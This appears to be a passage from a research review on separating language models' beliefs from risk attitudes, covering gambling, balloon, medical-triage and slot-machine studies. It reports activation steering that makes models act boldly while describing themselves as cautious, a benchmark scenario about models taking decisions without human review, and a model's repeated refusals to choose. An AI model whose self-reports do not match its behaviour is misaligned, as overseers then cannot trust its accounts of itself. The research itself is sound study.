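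These experiments are about a model's confidence in its own answers, and the probability it states for a balloon surviving may work differently. But if it works the same way, asking the model for its belief won't separate belief from risk attitude. A model that thinks like Ann, and stops at 43 pumps because it dislikes risk, might let its reluctance to pump affect its answer and say the balloon has a 44% chance of surviving. Its stated probability would then match its choice, and we couldn't tell it apart from Cara.

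To test whether a model's preferences affect the probability it states, an experimenter can change only the pay per pump or the prize for a burst, then ask for the probability again in a fresh context. Neither change affects the balloon's chance of bursting, so if the stated probability shifts with the money by more than it varies between repeats of the same prompt, it reflects the model's preferences as well as its belief.

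## What risk attitudes do language models show when the odds are given or measured?

When a prompt states the odds, a model doesn't have to guess them, so pessimism is a much less likely reason for caution, though the model could still misread or ignore the odds. The remaining reasons are curved utility, probability weighting, or a dislike of one outcome for its own sake. These are the same reasons that Ann, Wanda and Emma stay at 43 pumps after an experimenter announces the odds.

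### A coin flip for 20 tokens

In the Rethink Priorities study *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number of tokens for certain. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each amount 50 times. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of sure choices and took the certainty equivalent to be the amount where the curve crosses 50%. Ann's certainty equivalent would be 5 tokens, because √5 is half of √20, and a risk-neutral player's would be 10.

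OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality over time. Their certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. For example, the smallest model's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 to 7.06 between the GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 generations. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble pays 10 tokens on average, probably because of how models choose when the sure amount is also 10. If a model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 over the gamble, its curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. A slightly risk-averse model that valued the gamble at 9.2 tokens would make the same choices, so the test can't detect very mild risk aversion.

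GPT-4.1's figure of 7.57 tokens could come from a utility function that raises the number of tokens to the power 0.71, or from giving a 50% chance a weight of 38%. If either pattern carried over to a balloon with stated odds, it would be best to stop after 53 pumps.

Mikaelson and colleagues note that someone may take a small sure sum because she wants certainty or because she has no use for a large one, and they acknowledge that they did not try to separate these possibilities. They also tested only gambles with even odds, so a model could treat small probabilities very strangely without the benchmark showing it.

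They consider risk neutrality easier to interpret. If a model maximises the average number of tokens, and extra tokens don't become more valuable as they accumulate, it must be risk-neutral. The second condition is needed because a player who squares both the probability and the money would also value the gamble at exactly 10 tokens. A gamble that pays something for the worse outcome distinguishes her from a risk-neutral player, as a prize for a burst balloon does. She would value an even chance of $5 or $15 at only $8.66, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, the version used in most of the later tests, was risk-neutral in that gamble.

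### An attitude or a calculation?

A risk attitude should not depend on how a question is presented, so the researchers reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the sure amounts either together or one at a time. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The first column is a standard deviation and the others are the largest differences between versions, so higher numbers mean a less stable model.

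| | Repeats of one prompt | Order of options | Amounts together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four, but the paper's text reverses these scores in places and describes it as much more stable than the others.

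Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models have become more stable because they increasingly just calculate expected values and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, the older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier by showing all the sure amounts together or asking for reasoning before the answer.

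Two other language models classified 13,538 explanations the models wrote for choices that went against the higher average. Most models, both old and new, had calculated the average in at least 93% of their explanations, and they rarely got it wrong. The older models more often gave the story around the gamble more weight than the numbers. Among choices that followed the higher average, the share of explanations that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues note that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice.

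Models can also make stable choices without calculating averages. When a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, models were cautious, and rewording the scenario barely changed their choices. Their choices were much less stable when the bad outcome was just a lower number and the prompt didn't say how much that mattered. The researchers tentatively conclude that models are stable when a scenario points to one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise the average.

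### Caution that may not be about risk

In another test, the same models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average to avoid the $10 gamble and about 15% to avoid the $10 million one. The share rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from nothing to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

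Neither Ann's utility nor Wanda's weighting makes caution rise with the stakes. Ann would give up 6.7% at every scale and Wanda 25%, because multiplying both payoffs by a million doesn't change how either of them compares the options. We'd expect rising caution from someone with savings, who hardly notices $10 either way but values a second $5 million less than the first. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human choices in their training data, or that later training made them more careful when the consequences are larger.

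Who gets the tokens also matters to some models. These are the certainty equivalents for the coin flip when the model chose for itself, for a person, and for another AI system:

| | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
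| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no reliable distinction. When the tokens were for a person, the model was prompted to estimate what that person would prefer. Opus 5's 7.98 may therefore be a prediction that people dislike risk, which is quite accurate for most people. So a belief about the user can still affect the choice even when the coin's odds are fixed.

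The researchers then added consequences to the tokens. More tokens would give the model more computing power, steer its future answers more strongly towards helpfulness, or earn a person $10 each. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react. The prompts gave no exchange rate between tokens and computing power, so a model could reasonably treat the first few tokens as the most useful. That curved utility could produce caution without any dislike of risk.

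The label "risk-averse" can be misleading, as a scenario about autonomy shows. One option let the model make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gave it an even chance of making 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote in its explanation, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake". If that explanation is accurate, the choice has little to do with risk. The benchmark treats more autonomy as better, so a model that prefers less will look extremely risk-averse.

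Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, and most of all in those about its own autonomy and influence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly averse in only one, where the model managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 wrote that although the gamble had the higher average, a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Economists call this curved utility.

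Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, whereas Opus 5 never did in 17,750 attempts. Opus 5.5 refused every time the tokens were its own, 69% of the time when they were for a person, and up to a third of the time for some gambles presented without a story. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals in their introduction as more extreme risk aversion, but a refusal doesn't favour either option and gives no certainty equivalent. Their results suggest that the wording of the prompt was responsible. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first.

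### Odds learned from past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. To look for a similar gap in models, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4.

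Each pair also came in a version with losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues call the difference in choices between the two formats the *description-history gap*.

The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Across all the prompts, the choices of the three commercial models in this group correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral player. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. These models were also sensitive to the order of the options, and more sensitive than people to whether the prompt was framed in terms of gains or losses. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to risk neutrality, but asking for a mathematical explanation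 often moved them back.

When given histories instead of stated odds, all seven commercial models became less like the risk-neutral player, whereas people became more like it. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models.

The choices can't establish that the conversational models misjudged the odds in the histories, partly because each history is a random sample. The first pair of gambles has almost equal averages ($33 and $32.64), so in nearly half of all pairs of 20-payoff histories the option with the lower true average has the higher observed one. A model that averaged both lists perfectly would then make a different choice from the one it makes with stated odds. Ge and colleagues used only four histories of each length, so these chance differences may not cancel out.

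A model might also count correctly but give too much weight to rare payoffs, avoid gambles whose odds nobody has confirmed, or make a mistake in the averaging. The experiment did not ask for probabilities, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. A third version of each prompt could state the payoff frequencies in that particular history. Both formats would then contain the same information, and any remaining gap would have to come from how the model handled it. Asking the model how often each payoff had occurred would reveal miscounting.

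Ge and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter model of choice, in which one parameter is the power applied to money and another controls probability weighting. The estimates differed widely between versions of the model, which is a reason for caution about such fits. With stated odds, one version gave people a power of 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion, and a weighting parameter of 0.13, where 1 means no distortion. Another version, fitted to the same choices, gave 0.87 and 0.79. The two versions differ only in how they handle losses and randomness.

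The parameters are no more reliable for models that almost always follow a rule. With stated odds, the choices of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think correlated at 0.98 or higher, and the fit was almost perfect for both. Yet their exponents on money were 0.85 and 1.33, which makes the first look risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. Three pairs of gambles are evidently too few to rule out very different descriptions of nearly the same behaviour. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the estimates as precise.

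### Payoffs without doubts about the answer

A model that answers exam questions has to judge its own chance of being right, so its choices depend on belief as well as risk preference. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models questions with four possible answers and told them the scoring rules. Under one rule, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and declining to answer scored zero. A risk-neutral model should answer only if it is more than 8/9, or about 89%, confident. Under another rule, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so even a random guess would gain points on average.

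A model that answers too often under the first rule could be overconfident, risk-seeking, or bad at applying the rule. Wu and colleagues included an extreme case that helps separate these explanations. A right answer earned nothing, and a wrong one lost a point. Answering can't beat declining under that rule, whatever the model's confidence or attitude to risk. But the six models declined only 6–42% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions.

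The researchers then removed the questions. In this "pure gambling" version, the model either chose one of four boxes, only one of which was correct, or declined to choose. The payoffs were the same, but the model no longer had to judge whether it knew an answer. Under the extreme rule, the same models now declined 93–99% of the time. They could evidently work out what the payoffs implied, but usually failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

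Wu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in combining skills. Alternatively, training may have made the models inclined to answer for the sake of answering, much as Emma avoids bursts for reasons unrelated to money. Neither explanation involves a false belief about the odds or a taste for gambling, although someone who only counted answers might suspect either.

The researchers split the task into three separate steps, in which the models answered the question, estimated their confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. Under the rule with the 8-point penalty, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, where 1 is perfect. That was still below the zero that declining every question would have scored. Describing the same three steps in a single prompt had almost no effect. When guessing was worthwhile, the three-step procedure lowered scores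 slightly, because the models still declined some questions.

Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and GPT-5.6 Terra's near-correct thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's experiment suggest that newer models are much better at applying such rules. The method is still useful because a gamble with no question attached gives a baseline for how well a model handles payoffs. If a model plays that gamble well but answers too many real questions, the next step is to check its confidence.

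### Measuring the cost of a mistake

In many real decisions nobody knows the exact odds, but a researcher can measure the probability a model states and ask what preferences would explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with the four medical tasks from their belief tests. In each task, a model diagnoses a disease, rules it out or defers.

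The researchers assume that a correct decision costs nothing and that each of the other results has a fixed cost. If p is the model's stated probability of disease, the expected costs are

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed disease
- defer: cost of deferring.

The chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(−expected cost/β), where a larger β means more random choices. A computer searches for the costs that make the observed decisions most likely.

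The researchers can identify only the ratios between the costs, because doubling every cost and β together leaves the choice probabilities the same. They fix β at 1 and report how bad a missed disease or a deferral is compared with a false alarm.

Suppose a model's losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral. If its choices have little randomness, it will rule the disease out when the probability of disease, p, is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer can infer the relative sizes of the losses from these thresholds. At 50%, the model is indifferent between deferring and a 50% risk of a false alarm, so a deferral must be half as bad as a false alarm. At 12.5%, deferring is as bad as a 12.5% risk of missing the disease, so a missed disease must be 0.5/0.125 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

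This only works if the model acts on the probability it states. If it reported the squares of the probabilities it acts on, the thresholds would appear to be 1.6% and 25%, and the same calculation would imply that a missed disease is 48 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities typically changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, but their check doesn't cover a consistent distortion such as squaring.

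The fitted costs can also reflect attitudes to risk. The cost of deferring is known in advance, while either diagnosis is a gamble, so a risk-averse model would defer more often, and its fitted cost of deferring would be low. In some tasks, the models deferred almost every time when the prompt gave only the medical evidence, and the fitted cost of deferring was close to zero. When a model rarely makes a diagnosis, its choices also give little evidence about which kind of wrong diagnosis it treats as worse.

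The researchers asked the models to describe their own costs as well. They then calculated how often a model's decisions were the best ones given its stated probabilities and a particular set of costs:

| | Self-described costs | Costs fitted to the decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
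| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. That might account for the whole difference between the first two columns for Llama, but the other gaps are too large for it to explain alone. When asked, the models generally rated a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied, so asking a model about its preferences can't replace observing its choices.

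When models were told which costs to use, their fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short of the target and others went past it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, though its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often.

The last column of the table comes from a prompt that included the probability the model had stated in a separate context. This gave the model no new information about the patient, but the model became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict the benefit of supplying true probabilities by changing only the model's beliefs and keeping its fitted costs the same. Their predictions correlated slightly negatively with the actual benefit (−0.26).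 Also updating the costs raised the correlation to 0.75, but they had estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were predicting.

An experimenter who tells Cara the odds assumes that only her belief changes, but that assumption seems unsafe for these models. If a model stops at 43 pumps and moves to 64 once the prompt states the odds, it may have been too pessimistic about them, or it may decide differently when the prompt contains a probability. As a control, the experimenter could put the model's own stated survival probabilities in the prompt. If the model still moves from 43, correcting its beliefs can't fully explain the move to 64.

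### Fitting distortion and risk aversion together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tried to estimate both distortion of the odds and attitude to risk from one task, the Cambridge Gambling Task. A player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden at random in one of them. She guesses the colour of the box that hides the coin and bets between 5% and 95% of her points. She can always see how many boxes there are of each colour, so she knows the odds.

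All five models picked the more common colour almost every time, unlike the 120 human players. The models' bets varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, close to the 95% that maximises the average score. GPT-4o generally bet less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%.

People raised their bets much more than the models did as the odds improved. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, Ann would ideally bet about 38% of her points, and with nine and one she would bet the maximum. A player who bet half her points both times would seem less risk-averse than Ann in the first case and much more risk-averse in the second. Bets that stay near half as the odds change therefore look more like a habit than a consistent attitude to risk.

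To estimate distortion, the fitted model uses the formula

P(red) = c × r^α / [c × r^α + (1 − c) × (1 − r)^α],

where r is the share of red boxes, c is a bias towards one colour and α is the distortion. With six red boxes and no colour bias, P(red) is 60% if α is 1 and 88% if α is 5. The fitted model uses this number both as the chance that the player picks red and, once she has, as the probability of winning that she uses to choose her bet.

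A player who thinks red has a 60% chance should pick it every time, not 60% of the time, because it is always the better guess. The formula can represent such consistent choices only with a high α. Li and colleagues found a higher α in all five models than in people, and concluded that the models overestimate the chances of likely events. But a model that estimates the odds exactly and always picks the better colour would also have a high α.

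Todesco, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Loss Sensitivity During Treatment in Concurrent Disorders Inpatients*, applied a version of this model to 50 psychiatric patients and 50 other people. They also call α "probability distortion", but they describe higher values as "more optimal choices". The patients had lower α, which by that description means they chose colours less well.

The risk parameter, ρ, has a separate problem. Li and colleagues call it risk aversion, while Todesco and colleagues call it sensitivity to losses. In the version that Li and colleagues give, a player with S points who bets a share b has a utility of log[1 + S(1 + b)] if she wins and log[1 + ρS(1 − b)] if she loses. If P is her probability of winning, calculus puts her best bet at

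b = 2P − 1 + P/(ρS) − (1 − P)/S.

With 100 points and a 60% chance of winning, the best bet is 20.2% when ρ is 1 and 19.7% when ρ is 10, so a tenfold increase in "risk aversion" hardly changes the bet. Only a very small ρ makes much difference, and it raises the bet. Bets as low as Gemini's at favourable odds must therefore come from the model's randomness parameter or from a different P.

Different values of the two parameters can also produce the same bet. With six boxes against four, a bet of about 77% fits a player who thinks her chance of winning is 88% (α = 5, ρ = 1). It also fits a player who knows the chance is 60% but hardly minds losing (α = 1, ρ ≈ 0.01). The fit separates the two parameters using how often players pick the more common colour. That would work only if people and models chose colours in proportion to their beliefs, which models clearly don't have to do.

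The task doesn't separate distorted beliefs about the odds from an attitude to risk, even though the odds are on the screen. The fit would improve with separate parameters for how consistently a player picks the better colour and how likely the player thinks that colour is to win. A researcher could also ask the player how likely the colour is to win. If a language model answers 60% and still bets 90% of its points, distorted beliefs about the odds are a poor explanation for the bet.

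## What have sequential gambles shown about language models?

Researchers have had language models pump balloons, turn over cards, play slot machines and fly drones. In many of these games, the model had to guess the odds, and the main studies included no question about the probability of a loss. A model that stops early in these games could therefore be like Ann, who dislikes risk, or like Cara, who expects a burst.

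*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, includes an early example of a sequential gamble. Its balloon game has ten balloons of each of three types, whose chance of bursting on the first pump is 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128 and rises with each pump. The types are labelled A, B and C instead of by colour, so the model has to learn from its own bursts which type is which. *CogBench* uses the game to assess risk-taking, but a model that pumps the sturdy balloons only a few times may not have learned that they are sturdy.

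### Changing a model from the inside

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the balloon and card tasks to four small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The balloon prompt included the pay per pump and a warning that the balloon would burst at an unknown point. The card prompt included the odds and payoffs, as the human version does. In both tasks, the model chose the number of pumps or cards in advance.

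The researchers also gave the models a general personality test and a questionnaire asking how likely they would be to do 30 risky things. Neither asked about balloons, so "self-report" here means a model's description of its own character, not its belief about the odds.

Kocielnik and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity, or *activations*, much as Kumaran and colleagues did to raise and lower confidence. They averaged the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then added the difference between the averages, called a *direction*, to the model's activations while it played or filled in a questionnaire. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random directions.

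Some directions came from descriptions of risk-loving and cautious people. These changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but didn't change play in any of 40 combinations. Other directions came from contrasting games in which the model would choose to go far with games in which it would choose to stop early. These changed play in all 16 combinations, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the self-reports. By combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs, the researchers could make a model play more boldly while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model, so asking a model about its character is a poor way to measure its risk attitude.

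It is harder to say what the directions that changed play were changing. Suppose one of them moves a model from 43 pumps to 64. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model had Cara's belief, and the direction corrected it.
- The model had Ann's utility, and the direction made it risk-neutral.
- The direction made the model write larger numbers.

Two extra questions, asked in separate contexts with the direction switched on, would help to tell these cases apart. One would ask for the chance that the balloon survives 43 pumps, and the other for the chance that it bursts within 43. In the first case, the answers would go from 44% and 56% to 66% and 34%. In the second, they would stay at 66% and 34%. In the third, both would probably rise, although they should add up to 100%. Kocielnik and colleagues did not ask for the chance of a burst.

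They also tested for the third explanation in another way. They built twelve directions for features such as large quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed these from the directions that changed play. The directions built from the model's choices kept 74% of their effect on play, while those built from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" kept only 32%. Most of that loss came from removing the quantities. So a tendency to favor large numbers seems to explain much of the effect of the instruction-based directions, but less of the effect of the choice-based ones.

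The directions built from choices also had little effect outside the game they came from. One built from balloon choices could raise the chance of choosing more than half the maximum number of pumps from about 31% to 69%, but it had almost no effect on choices in the card game. On average, these directions kept 7% of their effect in the other task. A general taste for risk or a general liking for large numbers should have carried over. A belief about balloons need not affect choices about cards, so the result is compatible with a change in belief, but it is equally compatible with a change in some habit that the model has only in that game.

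Another reason to suspect belief is how the researchers built the card directions. They ranked card games by how many cards the model would turn, then contrasted the top half with the bottom half. If the model plays at all sensibly, the top half will contain more games with few loss cards, so the direction may partly represent "there are few loss cards here". Adding it could make the model act as though the odds were better than those given in the prompt. Stating the odds therefore doesn't guarantee that belief stays fixed when the activations are altered.

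The balloon results need extra caution. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability that each model gave to every possible number as its next output, rather than letting the model write out an answer. Valid answers had 98% of the probability in the card game but about 4% in the balloon game, because the models would usually have begun with something other than a bare number. Balloon prompts can still be compared with each other, but the comparisons describe answers that the models would rarely have given.

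### Slot machines and the decision to keep playing

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. A spin paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so it lost 10% of the stake on average. The game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100.

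A loss on this machine costs only the stake, whereas a burst balloon costs the whole pot. Stopping at once gives the highest average payoff on the machine, so the question is why a model would play at all.

A player who slightly overestimates her chance of winning could bet without loving risk. The true chance is 30%, and a risk-neutral player will bet if she thinks it is more than one in three. Someone with Ann's utility would make the first $10 bet if she put the chance above 35%. A player who knew the chance was 30% would make that bet only if she loved risk so much that her utility grew slightly faster than the square of her balance.

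The models differed greatly in how long they played:

| | Stopped without betting ($10 bets) | Average rounds ($10 bets) | Average rounds (own bets) | Bankrupt ($10 bets) | Bankrupt (own bets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.1% | 2.6 | 7.6 | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.2% | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 5.1 | 27.5 | 0% | 20.5% |
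| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 9.0 | 28.5 | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5% | 3.8 | 7.7 | 0% | 5.4% |

These figures are averages over 32 prompts, which covered every combination of five optional pieces of text. The pieces were an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the 30% chance of winning. Lee and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate the chance of winning, but they could compare results from prompts that stated that chance with results from prompts that did not.

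When models chose their own bets, telling them both the payout and the chance of winning did not reduce bankruptcy. Llama went bankrupt in 79.0% of games when told both and in 70.1% of the other games. The corresponding rates were 32.2% and 16.6% for Claude, 25.2% and 20.0% for GPT-4o mini, and 7.5% and 4.8% for Gemma.

Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of pieces in the prompt. Among prompts with equal numbers of pieces, they found that those with both odds statements had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. But this comparison is confounded by the target and the reward instruction, the two pieces that raised bankruptcy the most. A two-piece prompt with both odds statements can't contain either, while seven of the nine other two-piece prompts contain at least one. The simpler comparison is fairer in this respect because it balances the other three pieces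 exactly. A false belief about the chance of winning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these models kept playing.

The models might have known the odds without working out what followed from them. In another test, with bets of up to $70, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When models chose their own bets, this advice reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, even without the advice. The improvement is consistent with the models having failed to do the arithmetic on their own, but they may also have read the advice as a request to stop.

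Changing the betting rules is informative because the machine's odds stay the same. When the researchers set the stake at $70, Llama bet again after its first loss in 18% of the games that had one. When it chose a stake once and had to keep it, that figure was 45%. When it could choose a new stake every round, it always bet again after its first loss and went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average stake per round was the lowest of the three versions, at about $31. Llama may have a habit of answering a loss with a new bet whenever the prompt invites one, since neither a belief about the machine nor a simple taste for large gambles seems to explain these results.

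Lee and colleagues' second game comes closer to measuring risk attitude, because it always stated the odds. Each round offered a safe exit and three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the riskiest gamble had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake, and the least risky had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times. The riskiest and least risky gambles had the same average loss. When the prompt did not mention a target, Gemini chose the riskiest gamble 88% of the time and Claude chose it 2% of the time. Different beliefs about the odds can hardly explain that gap. But the riskiest gamble came last on the list for both models, so Gemini may have preferred the last option.

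Telling the models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate in this game from about 19% to 36%. A target can make risky bets sensible even for someone who would otherwise avoid them, because a player who wants to turn $100 into $200 in a losing game has a better chance with a few large gambles than with many small ones. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show a greater preference for risk.

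Like Kocielnik and colleagues, the researchers changed the models' behaviour by altering their activations. They compared the activations of Llama and Gemma in rounds with unusually bold and unusually cautious bets, after allowing for the balance and the round number. Adding the resulting direction raised both models' bets. They then tested four such directions on Gemma across three gambling games. Seven of the ten planned combinations worked, one short of the pass mark they had set beforehand. Some directions built in one game worked in another. The three games had the same average loss per dollar staked, so either a taste for risk or an expectation of winning may have carried over between them.

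### What a model expects when it stops

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) describes another slot-machine experiment, in which the model, GPT-4.1, did have to state its expectations. Each of the three machines paid double the stake on a win. One paid out 50% of the time, another 35%, and the third started at 40% and became more likely to pay out after each loss. GPT-4.1 was not told these odds.

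The prompt also gave the model one of three characters. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk". The middle-income character had $500 and was told to seek steady growth. The poor character had $50 and was told to "take calculated risks". In sessions of up to 50 rounds, the rich character lasted 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4.

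In each round, the model gave its decision and scores for risk, fairness and expected reward. The expected reward averaged +2.55 when it played and −9.58 when it stopped. Dubedy concludes that the model stops when it expects to lose, which would make belief the cause of stopping.

However, the two averages come mostly from different characters. The poor character apparently bet in 5,604 of its 5,609 recorded rounds, so it made about 84% of all the bets but almost none of the decisions to stop. The other two characters made the rest of those decisions in nearly equal numbers. The characters had different balances and instructions, so the gap between +2.55 and −9.58 doesn't show that any one of them changed its expectations before stopping.

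An expected reward also depends on the size of the bet. Someone who thinks she has a 45% chance of doubling her stake expects to lose 50 cents on a $5 bet and $10 on a $100 bet. A probability of winning would have been easier to interpret, especially if the model had given it in a separate context. The model gave its expectation and its decision in the same answer, so the expectation may have been a justification for the decision.

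The risk scores are ambiguous too. They averaged 63 for the poor character, 40 for the middle-income one and 18 for the rich one. If these scores measure perceived danger, the poor character saw the most danger and still played the longest, which would rule out optimism as the explanation. But a rich character about to stop may have been scoring the risk of stopping, which is low. The simplest explanation for the session lengths is that the model followed its instructions. Dubedy replies, correctly, that the instructions didn't specify anything like 37 rounds, but they did tell one character to take risks and another to avoid them.

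The model learned a little about the machines. Its average fairness score was 60 for the 50% machine and 54 for the 35% machine. Dubedy nevertheless concludes that the model's beliefs were rigid, because the poor character's risk score had almost no correlation with the round number (0.032). This is a weak test of learning, because a player who learns should see more risk after losses and less after wins, and these changes can cancel out in a correlation with the round number. Comparing the scores after lucky and unlucky starts would be a better test.

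### Comparing decisions at the same reported danger

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate belief from attitude directly. They tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, assigning a level of urgency to a patient based on changing vital signs, and dividing money among three assets after seeing their past prices. They never stated the odds, but in each task they asked for a danger rating from 0 to 100.

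The researchers sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. If x is the danger rating divided by 100, the model they fitted for each player and task is

log-odds of choosing category k or lower = θₖ − βx.

The four values of θ determine how often the player chooses each category when the danger rating is zero, and β determines how quickly this changes as the rating rises. The fit gives an average category for each rating, and Sun and colleagues average these over all ratings from 0 to 100 to get a score for risk attitude. For example, a player whose average category falls in a straight line from 5 to 1 scores 3. A player who is more cautious at the same reported danger, with an average that falls in a straight line from 4 to 1, scores 2.5.

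Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to boldest: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 1 for these five. The sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks, and including it lowers W to 0.62. All six models ranked in the same order in triage and investment, but the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33.

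Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it was, but it is still hard to attribute to luck. If the three orders were random, the chance that removing one of the six models would leave them identical is at most 1 in 2,400. So the models evidently differ in some stable way, though the difference may not be in risk attitude.

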